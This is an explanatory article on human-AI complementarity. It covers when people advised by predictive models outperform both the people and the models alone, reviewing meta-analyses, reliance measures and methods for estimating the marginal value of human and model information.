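# Human-AI complementarity: deciding what a predictive model should tell the person who uses it

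## What human-AI complementarity means

Human-AI complementarity occurs when a person using a predictive model makes better decisions than either the person or the model would make alone. The question comes up wherever a model advises and a person makes the final decision. A radiologist reads a scan with a model's estimate beside it, a judge sees a risk score before deciding on bail, and a loan officer sees a predicted chance of default. In each case, somebody has chosen whether the model shows a probability or only a verdict, whether it does so for every case or only some, and whether the person sees the output before or after studying the case. Those choices affect whether the person and the model together make better or worse decisions than either would alone.

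Complementarity is a demanding standard. If a hospital's doctors make fewer mistakes after it installs a diagnostic model, that is useful to know, but the model alone might have made even fewer.

### The setting

*A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) describes the arrangement in a form that fits most of the research. Each case has a true state that nobody can yet see, such as whether a patient has a disease. The doctor has some information about it from medical training, test results and how tired the patient looked on walking in. The model produces its own signal, such as a 30% probability of disease. The doctor sees both and decides. Once the true state is known, a loss function scores how bad the decision was, and it can count a missed disease as worse than a needless treatment. The quantity of interest is the average loss over many cases.

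Some of what the doctor knows is private information, meaning that the model never received it. In *Complementarity in Human-AI Collaboration*, Hemmer, Schemmer and colleagues (2024) give the example of a radiologist who has talked to the patient, while the model has only the pixels of the scan. The model can also have information that the person lacks. A driving assistant, for example, may use laser measurements that the driver cannot see. Even with identical information, a person and a model can reach different answers because they process it differently. Pairing them is useful only if their answers sometimes differ.

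### The terms

A person and a model achieve complementarity when their average loss together is lower than that of either one alone. This is also called "complementary team performance" or "human-AI synergy" (Ferrario, Facchini and Durán, 2026, *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*).

Augmentation is a weaker standard than complementarity. It requires only that the person do better with the model than without it, whether or not the model alone would do better still. Many experiments compare only assisted people with unassisted people, and *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?* (2026), a survey of chess research on humans, engines and language models, warns that such a comparison can establish only augmentation. For some outcomes, such as how much a student learns, no stronger claim is possible because there is no model-alone score for comparison.

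Reliance is how far a person's decision follows the model's advice. Over-reliance means following the advice when it is wrong and one's own answer was right. Under-reliance means keeping one's own answer when it is wrong and the advice is right. Both definitions depend on what the person would have answered unaided, so somebody who sees only the final decisions cannot tell an over-reliant doctor from one who would have made the same mistake anyway. Usage also varies. Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, call under-reliance "detrimental self-reliance" and reserve "under-reliance" for cases where a person abandons an answer that the model shares.

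A model is calibrated when its probabilities match actual frequencies, so that 80% of the cases to which it gives an 80% probability turn out true. Calibration matters because people have to decide when advice is good enough to accept. In *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues consider someone who can always find the right answer by working through the case. A correct decision gains one unit, a mistake loses one, and the effort of working through the case subtracts half a unit. Working through the case therefore yields 0.5, and accepting advice yields that much only if the advice is right at least 75% of the time. If advice given with 75% confidence is right only 60% of the time, accepting it yields 0.2. A calibrated model can still be unhelpful, however. A model that gave every patient the average rate of the disease would be perfectly calibrated but would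 not help anyone tell which patients are more likely to have it.

### Why free information should not hurt

The Bayesian benchmark is the decision quality of someone who correctly combines all the available information using the rules of probability. Amin and colleagues give an example in which combining it incorrectly leads to a large error. A disease affects one person in a thousand. The doctor and the model each catch 70% of the sick and wrongly flag 1% of the healthy, and their errors are unrelated. If only one of them has examined the patient and raises a flag, the probability of disease is 6.5%. If both examine the patient and both raise a flag, it is 83.1%. A doctor who averaged the two separate figures would stay at 6.5% and ignore nearly all the information added by the second flag.

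Someone who meets this benchmark never does worse on average after seeing free advice, because she can always ignore it and decide as she would have without it. She changes her decision only when that lowers her expected loss. She can still do worse in a particular case, since good advice is sometimes wrong. The guarantee also requires her to know how reliable the model is and how its evidence overlaps with her own, which few real users know.

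For a family of common loss functions that includes squared error, Amin and colleagues turn the argument into an identity:

gain from advice = marginal value of the advice − penalty for misuse

The marginal value is the loss that a perfect reasoner would save by adding the model's signal to what the person already knows, and it cannot be negative. The penalty measures how far the person's actual decisions are from those a perfect reasoner would make with the same information. Advice does harm when the penalty exceeds the marginal value. The identity's baseline is a person who, without advice, makes the best possible use of what they know. Real people fall short of that baseline, so an experiment that compares them with and without advice does not measure quite the same gain.

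Advice can do harm in one other way, by leading people to gather less evidence. A doctor who sees a confident prediction may not order the next test. *Does AI Help or Harm?* (Chen, Lin and Huang, 2026) shows that when gathering further evidence takes effort and getting advice does not, even a fully rational person can make worse final decisions after advice, though the effort saved makes up for the loss. So if people do worse with advice, the reason must be how they used it or what they stopped doing because of it.

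### One hundred cases

A small example makes the definitions concrete. A person and a model each answer the same 100 yes-or-no cases separately.

| | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Person right | 60 | 10 |
| Person wrong | 20 | 10 |

The person alone scores 70 and the model alone scores 80. Suppose the person then sees the model's answers and never abandons an answer that both of them gave. The 60 cases that both had right stay right and the 10 that both had wrong stay wrong, so the team's score depends on the 30 cases where they disagree. The model is right in 20 of these, and the person adopts its answer in a share *a* of them. The person is right in the other 10, and keeps their own answer in a share *b* of them. The team then scores 60 + 20*a* + 10*b*.

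| What the person does when the two disagree | *a* | *b* | Team score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always keeps own answer | 0 | 1 | 70 |
| Always adopts the model's answer | 1 | 0 | 80 |
| Tosses a coin | 0.5 | 0.5 | 75 |
| Chooses with some skill | 0.75 | 0.6 | 81 |
| Chooses with less skill | 0.75 | 0.4 | 79 |
| Always picks the right answer | 1 | 1 | 90 |

The pair that scores 81 has achieved complementarity, while the pair that scores 79 has achieved only augmentation, because the model alone would score one point higher. Both people lose 5 of the possible 90 through under-reliance, but the first loses 4 through over-reliance and the second loses 6. Two cases in a hundred is a small difference for an experiment to detect.

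To beat the model, the person needs 10*b* > 20(1 − *a*), which means they must overrule the model rightly more times than wrongly. Campagner and colleagues prove that this holds in general when the model is more accurate than the person and the person keeps any answer the two share.

The coin-tosser improves from 70 to 75 without any judgement about which disagreements are the model's mistakes. Anyone who adopts the model's answer in a fixed share *p* of disagreements, regardless of who is right, scores 70 + 10*p*, which is at most 80. So augmentation is easy when the model is better than the person. Urging people to trust the model more or less only changes *p*. To score above 80, a person needs some ability to tell the model's errors from their own.

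Real data can be put into the same form if people answer once before seeing the advice and once after. In one of seven clinical studies that Campagner and colleagues reanalysed, twelve radiologists classified knee scans with help from a simulated AI. They scored 76% alone, the AI scored 80%, and their final answers scored 77%. They scored below the AI mostly because they seldom switched to its answer when only it was right. They switched in 46 of those 284 readings, so *a* was about 0.16. In the 223 readings in which only the radiologists were right, they kept their answer in 202, so *b* was about 0.91.

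Complementarity appeared in three of the seven studies. Campagner and colleagues attribute its absence in the other four to a "dominance trap", in which a strong model makes people less willing to correct it. Their own counts fit this explanation poorly, because in all four studies cases of under-reliance outnumbered cases of over-reliance by more than five to one.

The score of 90 is the maximum only for someone who always chooses either their own answer or the model's. People occasionally reject their own answer even when the model agrees with it. The orthopaedists in one of the seven studies did so 26 times and were right in 10. When there are more than two possible answers, discussion can also lead to an answer that neither gave at first. Hemmer and colleagues imagine a radiologist who suspects a malignant tumour and a model that reports no cancer. Each has part of the evidence, and comparing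 that evidence might lead to the correct diagnosis, a benign tumour.

Ferrario and colleagues raise several objections to treating complementarity as the sole goal. The table can be filled in only once the correct answers are known, so it doesn't directly help a doctor with case 101. The criterion is also relative, so two very poor performers can meet it by doing slightly better together than either does alone. It also leaves out the resources used. If the model alone would score 80, a hospital might reasonably ask whether the 81st correct answer is worth a doctor's time on all 100 cases.

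### Where the question came from

Researchers were comparing people with formulas long before machine learning. Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, trace the comparison to 1928, when the sociologist Burgess studied 3,000 parolees in Illinois. Burgess counted how many of 21 favourable factors each offender had. Three prison psychiatrists also made forecasts. They were slightly better than the count at predicting who would succeed on parole but much worse at predicting who would fail, and they left many cases undecided. By 1954 there were about 20 such comparisons. Paul Meehl reviewed them in a book that upset many clinicians by showing that the statistical method had equalled or beaten clinical judgment in every one.

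Four decades later, Grove and Meehl reviewed 136 studies. The formula was clearly better in 64, the two were about equal in another 64, and the clinician was better in 8. In most of these studies the clinicians had all of the formula's data and more, so extra information did not reliably lead to better predictions. Grove and Meehl rejected the reply that the two methods complement each other, arguing that someone still has to decide how to turn a file on one patient or offender into a prediction. But their tally compared the two methods and did not measure how well a clinician would predict after reading the formula's output.

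Engineers and psychologists who studied cockpits and control rooms came closer to that question. In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley used "misuse" for over-reliance on automation and "disuse" for under-reliance. Dzindolet, Dawe and colleagues (2001), in *A Framework of Automation Use*, a report for the US Army, noted that operators often did both. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, put students in a simulated flight task, some with a computer that monitored the systems and recommended actions. The computer was very reliable but not perfect, and the students without it did better. The students with the computer also had the flight instruments, so a perfect reasoner could have ignored its recommendations and done no worse than without it.

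From about 2019, studies of human-AI teams routinely compared the team with the model alone as well as with people alone. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) reexamined earlier experiments in which explanations from an AI had improved people's decisions. In one, people spotted deceptive hotel reviews 51.1% of the time alone and 74.6% with the AI, but the AI alone reached 87.0%. The AI alone also beat the team in the other experiments they tabulated. For their own tests, with 1,626 participants, they chose cases on which people and the AI were about equally accurate. The team then beat both in every condition, but that result depended on their similar accuracy. According to a summary in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026), across 106 experiments, people working with AI did better on average than people alone but worse than whichever of the two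 was better alone.

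## How often the combination beats the better of the two

Those 106 experiments come from a meta-analysis, which pools the results of many earlier studies. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, searched three databases for experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They accepted only peer-reviewed papers in English that measured people alone, the AI alone and the two together, and that gave enough detail to calculate how much the scores varied. Their search returned 5,126 papers, of which 74 qualified. Many experiments tested several designs or measures of performance, so the 74 papers supplied 370 comparisons.

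### The average result

The experiments scored performance in different ways, so Vaccaro and colleagues converted every result to Hedges' *g*. Hedges' *g* is the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation, which measures how spread out the individual scores are. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

On average, the combination performed worse than the better of the person and the AI (*g* = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). If accuracy had a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, that would be a loss of 2.3 points. The combination performed better than people alone by an average of 0.64, or 6.4 points on the same scale.

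Compared with the AI alone, the combination averaged +0.30, though the interval (−0.03 to 0.62) includes zero. The combination can do better on average than people alone and better than the AI alone, yet worse than the better of the two, because the better party changes from one experiment to the next. Suppose people score 80 and the AI 60 in one experiment, the scores are reversed in another, and the combination scores 75 in both. The combination then beats each party's average of 70 by five points but falls five points short of the better party in each experiment.

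The combination did worse on average than the better of the two, but it still won in 140 (44%) of the 315 comparisons in which people made decisions that were scored on accuracy. That count includes wins small enough to be due to chance, and a single experiment often contributed several of the comparisons.

### Where the combination gained and lost

| Comparisons | Number | *g* against the better of the two (95% interval) |
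|---|---|---|
| All | 370 | −0.23 (−0.39 to −0.07) |
| AI better alone | 249 | −0.54 (−0.71 to −0.37) |
| Person better alone | 121 | +0.46 (0.28 to 0.65) |
| Decision tasks | 336 | −0.27 (−0.44 to −0.10) |
| Creation tasks | 34 | +0.19 (−0.09 to 0.48) |
| AI gave an explanation | 142 | −0.25 (−0.43 to −0.06) |
| No explanation | 228 | −0.21 (−0.41 to −0.01) |
| AI's confidence shown | 101 | −0.12 (−0.31 to 0.07) |
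| Confidence not shown | 269 | −0.29 (−0.50 to −0.08) |

The combination usually did worse than the better of the two when the AI was better alone, and usually did better when the person was. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment by Cabrera, Perer and Hong, who used the same interface and an equally accurate AI for several tasks. At spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone scored 55%, the AI 73% and the combination 69%. At identifying birds, people alone scored 81%, the AI 73% and the combination 90%.

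Malone's explanation, in an interview with MIT Sloan, is that people who are better at a task are probably also better at knowing when to trust the AI. That is plausible, but the same pattern could appear without any difference in that skill, because mostly keeping your own answers does little harm when they are better than the AI's. In the earlier example of 100 cases, suppose a person keeps 95% of their own right answers when the AI disagrees and adopts 30% of the AI's right answers when their own are wrong. If the AI scores 80 alone and the person 70, the combination scores 75.5, which is worse than the AI alone. If the person scores 80 and the AI 70, the combination scores 82, which is better than the person alone.

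The type of task mattered too. On average, the combination did worse than the better of the two on decision tasks, in which people choose from a set of options or give a number. It did better than either alone on creation tasks, in which people produce something open-ended, such as a text or an image, but with only 34 comparisons this gain is not distinguishable from zero. The difference between the two types of task is statistically significant. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creative work contains routine parts that an AI can fill in while the person supplies the idea. In most of the decision tasks, the person and the AI each made the whole decision.

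Neither explaining the AI's predictions nor showing its confidence made a detectable difference. Many researchers had spent years on these two features, and Vaccaro and colleagues suggest giving them less attention.

That advice may be premature. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy*, re-examined the same 74 studies and found that only 10 had told participants the right answer after each case. A typical participant worked through about 30 cases in one session, with no practice and no way of learning when the AI was wrong. When the AI gave explanations, the combination averaged +0.30 relative to the better party if participants got this feedback, and −0.31 if they didn't. The overall average for explanations could therefore hide a benefit for people who can check them. However, the positive figure comes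 from only 24 comparisons, and its interval runs from −0.18 to 0.48. None of the studies assigned feedback at random, so other differences between the experiments might explain the result.

### How far the average carries over to a new system

Vaccaro and colleagues attribute 97.7% of the variation between comparisons to real differences and the rest to sampling error. In their model, the true effects have a standard deviation of about 1.1, nearly five times the average loss. If those effects follow a bell curve, about 42% of them are above zero, close to the 44% from the direct count. The same calculation gives about 32% for comparisons in which the AI alone beat the human alone. These rough percentages are more useful to a designer than the average because they show that complementarity is not rare, though a designer can't safely assume it.

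Whether these results apply to a particular hospital or bank depends on how closely its arrangement resembles the experiments. In 164 of the 370 comparisons, the participants were crowdworkers, people who do short paid tasks online. Compared with the better of the human and the AI alone, the combination did somewhat worse with crowdworkers than with other participants (−0.29 against −0.14), but the difference was not statistically significant. Experts and non-experts had the same average, −0.23. The use of crowdworkers therefore does not seem to explain the loss, although few of them have a radiologist's training or access to information like a patient's history.

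The choice of tasks and AI could push the average either way. One referee, in Nature Human Behaviour's *Peer Review Information* on the paper, pointed out that researchers tend to study tasks that AI does well, which leaves people less to add. But researchers also made the AI weaker than it had to be, which gives people more errors to correct. In 65 comparisons they simulated the AI and so decided how often it would be wrong, and Bansal, Wu and colleagues chose cases that removed the AI's usual lead.

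In more than 95% of the systems tested, a person saw the AI's output and then made the final decision. Only three experiments, which supplied four comparisons, used a division of labour fixed in advance. One of the three used deferral, in which the model classified the images where its confidence was expected to exceed a person's and passed the rest to people. The combination reached 84%, against 67% for people alone and 75% for the AI alone. The four comparisons averaged +0.22, with an interval from −0.42 to 0.87, which is too wide to show whether dividing the work helps. The base rate therefore applies to giving people advice on every case and has little bearing on other ways of combining people and AI.

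The comparison with the better party is also biased against the combination. Researchers use the same scores to identify the better party and to compare it with the combination, and luck tends to raise the higher of two scores. Suppose a person and a model are each right 75% of the time, and an experiment measures each one's accuracy with an independent standard error of two percentage points. The higher of the two measurements will average about 76.1%, so a combination that is also right 75% of the time will, on average, appear about one percentage point worse. This bias matters most when the person and the model are about equally accurate. It probably accounts for little of the loss in experiments where the AI was much more accurate than the person.

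The same referee made the more basic objection that average accuracy leaves out the main reason for keeping people involved in bail decisions or radiology, which is the fear of rare and very harmful mistakes. Suppose an ordinary error does 1 unit of harm and a disastrous one does 100. A model that makes 20 errors in 1,000 cases, two of them disastrous, does 218 units of harm. A combination that makes 30 errors, one of them disastrous, does only 129, but a comparison of accuracy would count it as a failure. Vaccaro and colleagues accepted the point and recommended measures that weight errors by the harm they do. But the objection shows only that people might be worth keeping for this reason. Someone would still have to measure whether they catch the disastrous errors, and an experiment with a few dozen cases per person will contain hardly any.

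Publication bias is a smaller worry for the main result. Vaccaro and colleagues found no sign of it in the comparisons with the better party, and if journals did prefer successes, the true loss would be larger than reported. They did find signs of it in the comparisons with people alone, so the gain of 0.64 may be too high.

### Reviews from 2025 and 2026

The 2024 figures came mostly from classifiers and other predictive models that predate current AI. The combination's performance may have been improving, since its average difference from the better of the two rose from −0.56 in papers from 2020 to +0.11 in papers from the first half of 2023.

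More recent evidence does not support that trend. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, such as chatbots and image generators, with almost no overlap in studies. By October 26, 2026 they had 1,955 comparisons of the combination with people alone, from 420 papers, and the combination averaged a gain of 0.53. Only 54 of roughly 450 experiments had also measured the AI alone. In those 54, the combination averaged −0.35 against the better of the person and the AI, with an interval from −0.52 to −0.18. Leaving out eight outlying experiments reduced the loss to −0.20. In 2024 the same three researchers had recommended generative AI for creation tasks as an especially promising direction, but combinations with generative AI have so far still averaged a loss against the better of the two.

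Some details did change. Experiments that divided the work between people and AI now had better results on both comparisons, and those with explanations had larger gains over people alone. Vaccaro and colleagues treat both findings as hypotheses to test, because such experiments may also differ from the rest in other ways and the analysis did not correct for the number of features compared.

AI agents did nearly all the work of this review, from finding papers to extracting the numbers. The researchers checked 30 papers at each stage. A second agent, built on another company's model, agreed with 90% of the screening decisions and 83% of the decisions on full papers, and found no wrong figures in the 30 papers whose numbers it checked. Extraction errors are therefore unlikely to explain the loss. A more serious limitation is that the review includes only peer-reviewed work, which takes time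 to publish, so many of the experiments probably used models weaker than today's.

Reviews within a single field often cannot show how often the combination beats the better of the two. *Diagnostic accuracy of artificial intelligence-assisted radiology assessment of cancer*, a systematic review, pools 23 studies of clinicians with and without AI, but its pooled comparison does not include the AI alone. With AI, clinicians detected 79% of cancers instead of 66% and correctly cleared 87% of healthy cases instead of 82%. The difference in overall accuracy was not statistically significant.

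### When the model is far ahead

In October 2026 Microsoft reported a much larger gap between model and physician than in the earlier examples. *Building Medical Superintelligence* (Microsoft AI, 2026) accompanied a paper in *Science* on MAI-DxO, a system in which several simulated doctors propose diagnoses, order tests and debate the results. According to *의사보다 낫네* ("Better than a doctor"; 박, 2026), the system was right on 83% of 304 very difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, while physicians were right on 22% unaided and 36% with textbooks and internet searches. On a set of emergency cases, the system scored 80% and physicians 47%.

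These figures compare the system with physicians who worked without it, so they don't measure how well the two would do together. They do show that the combination would have little room for error. If the physicians' mistakes were unrelated to the system's, then in 100 of the difficult cases only the system would be right in about 53, and only a physician with reference materials would be right in about 6. A physician who overruled the system in just those 6 cases would raise the number of correct diagnoses from 83 to 89. But a physician who also wrongly rejected the system's diagnosis in more than 6 of the 53 would leave the combination worse than the system alone. The radiologists in the knee-scan study described earlier rejected the AI's answer in 84% of the readings where only the AI was right. The estimate of 6 is also probably too high, since a case the system gets wrong is likely to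 be hard for a physician too.

For a task like this, the overall rate of 44% is too optimistic a starting estimate. The 32% rate for cases where the AI alone outperforms the person is a better one, though it may still be too high when the gap between them is this wide. As models improve, the AI alone will be better at more tasks, unless people contribute something the model lacks.

The gap may be smaller in a hospital than in the simulation. According to 박, TechCrunch noted that the physicians were generalists, whereas hospitals give cases this difficult to specialists or teams. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) adds that the simulation did not establish any effect on patients. A physician at the bedside may also have private information that a simulated case leaves out. Microsoft has arranged a study with real patients at Beth Israel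 Deaconess Medical Center in Boston.

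## Testing whether the person and the model know different things

A hospital can partly find out in advance whether its physicians could add anything to a system like Microsoft's. It needs past cases that record the diagnosis a physician made without seeing the model's answer, the model's answer, and the correct diagnosis. It can then estimate how much better the best possible decision would be with both answers than with only one. If having both answers barely improves that decision, a better screen or more training won't help much.

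### The value of a signal

The value of a signal is how much a perfect reasoner could reduce their average loss by using it, compared with knowing only how common each outcome is. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-Making* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with an umbrella. Getting caught in the rain without one is a loss of 100, carrying one on a dry day is a loss of 50, and the other two outcomes involve no loss. Suppose it rains on 30% of days. Never taking the umbrella loses 30 a day on average and always taking it loses 35, so the best policy without a forecast is never to take it. Suppose also that half of all mornings are cloudy, and that rain follows 50% of cloudy mornings and 10% of clear ones. Someone who takes the umbrella only on cloudy mornings loses 17.5 a day on average. The value of looking at the sky is therefore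 12.5 a day, out of the 30 that a perfect forecast would save.

The same calculation works when the signal is a person's judgement, H, or a model's prediction, A. Writing v for value, the marginal value of the model is

v(A|H) = v(A,H) − v(H)

Here v(A,H) is the value of having both A and H. The marginal value of the person is v(H|A) = v(A,H) − v(A), which limits how far the person and model together can beat a calibrated model. Similarly, v(A|H) limits how much advice can add to a person's best judgement.

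### Why the more accurate model can be worth less

Suppose three unrelated factors determine house prices. Size accounts for 50% of the variance, location for 30% and condition for 20%. A valuer uses only size, so their average squared error is 50, on a scale where always guessing the average price gives an error of 100. The valuer can choose between two models.

| | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
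| What it uses | Size and condition | Location and condition |
| Error of the model alone | 30 | 50 |
| Lowest possible error with the valuer | 30 | 0 |
| Marginal value of the model, v(A\|H) | 20 | 50 |
| Marginal value of the valuer, v(H\|A) | 0 | 50 |

Model X is more accurate, but it already contains everything the valuer knows. The valuer would do better with it than without it, but could never do better than the model alone. Model Y is no more accurate than the valuer, yet together they could price every house correctly.

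A signal that is useless alone can be decisive when combined with another. In *Unexploited Information Value in Human-AI Collaboration*, Guo, Hartline and colleagues (2024) give the example of predicting whether two random bits, each 0 or 1, differ. Knowing one bit doesn't help, but knowing both gives the answer. So the person's and the model's individual accuracies don't show whether they would complement each other. Campagner and colleagues cite a theorem by Peng and co-authors that a rule for combining a person and a model based only on their overall accuracies cannot, in general, achieve complementarity.

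### Estimating marginal value from past decisions

Guo, Wu and colleagues treat the person's recorded decisions as a signal like any other. Their reasoning is that any information a person uses must eventually show up as variation in what they decide. The estimate then takes four steps:

1. Fit a program that predicts the true answer from the person's decisions alone.
2. Fit another that predicts it from the person's decisions and the model's predictions together.
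3. For each case, find the decision that minimises expected loss according to each program.
4. Average the difference in actual loss between the two sets of decisions. This is v(A|H).

Swapping the person and the model gives v(H|A). Scoring has to use different cases from fitting, because a program with more inputs can fit chance patterns more closely. The programs' probabilities also need to be calibrated, since the method treats them as a perfect reasoner's beliefs.

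Guo and colleagues applied the method to a deepfake experiment that Groh and co-authors published in 2022. In the experiment, 5,524 people watched videos and gave the probability that each was fake. They then saw the prediction of a model with 65% accuracy and could revise their answer. The data also included labels for seven features of each video, such as blurriness or a flickering face. Guo and colleagues measured the value of each source as a share of the value of all this information combined. The model's predictions held about 65% of the total value and people's unaided answers about 15%. The answers people gave after seeing the predictions held about 30%, less than half as much as the predictions themselves.

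These shares overlap, so people could add anything from zero to 35% to the model, and the 15% does not measure that contribution. The total also covers only what somebody recorded, and a perfect reasoner who watched the videos might learn much more.

The features give some idea of what people and the model each missed. In the 2024 analysis of the same data, Guo and colleagues found that a flickering face was the clue people neglected most and the model neglected least. The model made the least use of whether a video showed someone with dark skin, which people used more. Seeing the model's prediction brought people's answers somewhat closer to what the flicker implied, but they still neglected the flicker far more than the model did.

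Chest X-rays gave a more promising result. The human signal was the radiologist's written report, and the correct answer came from blood tests for troponin and NT-proBNP, which doctors use to detect heart problems. Guo and colleagues tried five image models and found that the reports and each model contained useful information that the other lacked. Complementarity was therefore possible, though the result doesn't show that a radiologist could achieve it by looking at a model's prediction.

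Guo and colleagues asked 421 online participants to estimate house prices before and after getting advice from a model. Two of the six facts about each house were hard to interpret because they had meaningless names and rescaled values. One model used all six facts, with noise added to lower its accuracy, and the other used only the four readable ones. Both were off by about 14% on average. Used perfectly, the first would have improved on the best use of people's own estimates by 4.6 percentage points and the second by 2.0, though these figures don't measure how much people gained in practice.

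Participants' average error fell by 6.2 points with the first model and 6.0 with the second, with overlapping intervals. Both reductions were larger than the models' marginal values, probably because people's raw estimates were less accurate than the best predictions that could be made from them, so even redundant advice helped. Although the first model had more than twice the marginal value of the second, this made little difference by itself. The difference grew to 6.9 points against 5.3 when an explanation highlighted information the model had and the participant lacked.

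Past decisions have two other limitations as evidence. They show only what people could express, so a doctor who notices something worrying but can record only "admit" or "discharge" may appear to know less than they do. Some cases may also lack a correct answer to compare against. A court learns whether a defendant would flee only if the judge releases them, so its records lack outcomes for the people the judge considered most likely to flee.

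### Cases the model cannot tell apart

An average over all cases can hide the ones where a person is most useful. Guo and colleagues describe an approach by Alur, Raghavan and Shah for finding cases that people can distinguish but an algorithm cannot, and using human judgement to help predict the outcomes of those cases.

A test on this principle could use 200 patients to whom the model gave the same 30% probability of disease, 60 of whom turn out to be sick. A doctor who had not seen the prediction flagged 80 of them. If the doctor knew nothing beyond the model's prediction, about 30% of the flagged patients would be sick. Suppose that 36 of them (45%) are sick, compared with 24 (20%) of the other 120. To check whether this is luck, we can shuffle the flags at random among the 200 patients many times. Fewer than one shuffle in a thousand would put 36 or more sick patients in the flagged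 group, so the doctor almost certainly knows something the prediction leaves out.

The value of that knowledge depends on how much harm each kind of error does. If a missed disease and a needless treatment are equally bad, the best policy is to treat nobody in this group, because even the flagged patients are more likely to be healthy than sick. The doctor's flag then has no value for the decision. If a missed disease is three times as bad, treating all 200 patients does 140 units of harm (one for each healthy patient), while treating only the flagged patients does 116, so using the flag reduces harm by 24 units. A test for expertise should therefore come with an estimate of how much the expertise is worth, given the harm each error does in that setting.

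The test also doesn't show why the doctor does better. The doctor may have talked to the patients, or the model may have used its data poorly. In the second case, a better model might remove the doctor's advantage. One way to distinguish the two cases is to group patients by the data given to the model rather than by its prediction. If the doctor can still separate patients by outcome when their data are practically identical, the doctor is using information the model wasn't given.

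### Different information and different abilities

Hemmer and colleagues ran one experiment on each of these two sources of complementarity. They measured a pair's potential as the error it would avoid by always choosing whichever answer turned out to be better. This measure is more generous than marginal value. If two people answer yes-or-no questions by tossing coins, each is right half the time, and at least one is right 75% of the time. Their potential is therefore 25 percentage points, although neither coin has any marginal value. The measure works best for comparing conditions within an experiment.

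In the experiment on information, 101 people estimated the prices of 15 houses, first alone and then after seeing a model's estimate. The model was a random forest, which averages many decision trees, and it used each house's address, size and number of bedrooms and bathrooms. All the participants saw these facts too, and about half also saw a photograph of each house.

| Average error | Without photograph | With photograph |
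|---|---|---|
| People alone | $251,282 | $200,510 |
| Model alone | $163,080 | $163,080 |
| People with the model | $160,095 | $148,009 |
| Potential gain from always choosing the closer estimate | $42,995 | $61,970 |
| Share of that potential gain realised | 34% | 45% |

Without the photograph, the pair's lead over the model was small enough to be chance. With it, the pair was clearly better, even though people alone were still much less accurate than the model. The lead would have been larger if people had changed the model's estimates only in ways that brought them closer to the truth. Those with photographs gained $27,860 by correcting the model where their own estimate was closer, but lost a net $12,789 elsewhere, mostly by moving away from model estimates that were better than their own.

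The experiment on abilities gave people and models the same information. Hemmer and colleagues had 144 people identify objects in distorted pictures with help from one of two image classifiers. They trained one classifier in the usual way and the other with people's answers as well, so that it would learn to do well on pictures that people find hard. Each classifier was wrong on 4 of the 15 pictures (27%), and people alone were wrong on about 30%. People were wrong on 24.7% with help from the ordinary classifier and 14.6% with help from the one trained with people's answers.

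The complementary classifier's mistakes were also very easy to spot. People working alone were right 93% of the time on the pictures it got wrong, compared with 24% on the pictures the ordinary classifier got wrong. Hemmer and colleagues chose the 15 pictures so that the two classifiers would be equally accurate, but on the full test set the complementary one was wrong on 33.8% and the ordinary one on 26.7%. The experiment shows that different errors help when accuracy is equal, but not whether they help enough to make up for the seven percentage points of accuracy a designer would have had to give up here.

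A person and a model can also differ about what they are trying to predict. In *A Taxonomy of Human and ML Strengths in Decision-Making*, Rastogi, Leqi and colleagues (2022) sort the differences between people and models into four parts of a decision: task definition, input, internal processing and output. Differences in information and ability fall under input and internal processing. As an example of a difference in task definition, they note that a banker may care about the relationship with a client as well as the risk of default, while a model is trained only to minimise a specified average error. They also cite a hospital model that predicted the cost of a patient's care as a stand-in for how much care the patient needed, which led to worse decisions for Black patients than for white patients.

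Differences of this kind can distort the results of every test described so far, because the tests use the recorded outcome as the truth. If that outcome is cost, a nurse who recognises that a patient is very sick will appear to be wrong if the patient's care was cheap. It makes sense to decide what the outcome should be before estimating anybody's marginal value.

Some of the human strengths in the taxonomy reflect the limits of models at the time it was written. For instance, it lists learning from very few examples as a human advantage, but current language models can often learn a task from a handful of examples. Access to the patient in the room will likely remain a human advantage for longer than any particular skill at processing data.

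### When nobody knows how good the model is

All these estimates require known correct answers, and for a new model or a new kind of question there may be few or none. In *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, Byun and Wilder (2026) ask when a person can still be certain of doing better on average with the model than alone, so their result concerns augmentation.

The true quantity is θ (theta), H is the person's estimate of it, scaled to be the best forecast they can make alone, and A is the model's prediction. The person can easily collect many predictions and compare them with their own estimates to learn how A varies and how it correlates with H. But they remain uncertain about how closely A follows θ.

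Suppose the person adds a small multiple *b* of the model's prediction to their own estimate. Their average squared error changes by

*b*² Var(A) − 2*b* Cov(θ − H, A)

Var is the variance, and Cov is the covariance, which is positive when two quantities tend to rise and fall together. The change is an improvement for small positive *b* if Cov(θ − H, A) is positive, which means that the model's prediction tends to be high when the person's estimate is too low. Byun and Wilder prove that the person can be sure of this exactly when

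γ < δ × Var(H|θ) / Var(H)

- γ (gamma) is the largest covariance between the person's errors and the model's errors that the person considers possible.
- δ (delta) is the smallest covariance between the model's prediction and the truth that the person considers possible.
- Var(H) is how much the person's estimates vary across all cases.
- Var(H|θ) is how much they still vary among cases with the same true answer, so the ratio is the share of the variation that is noise.

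With δ = 0.4 and a ratio of 0.5, the limit on γ is 0.2. If the truth and the model's predictions each have a variance of 1, the person's own squared error is 0.5. By Byun and Wilder's formula, the largest guaranteed gain from a rule of this form is then 0.01 at γ = 0.1, only 2% of that error. The gain rises to 0.04 at γ = 0 and to 0.09, or 18%, at γ = −0.1, where the errors tend to offset each other.

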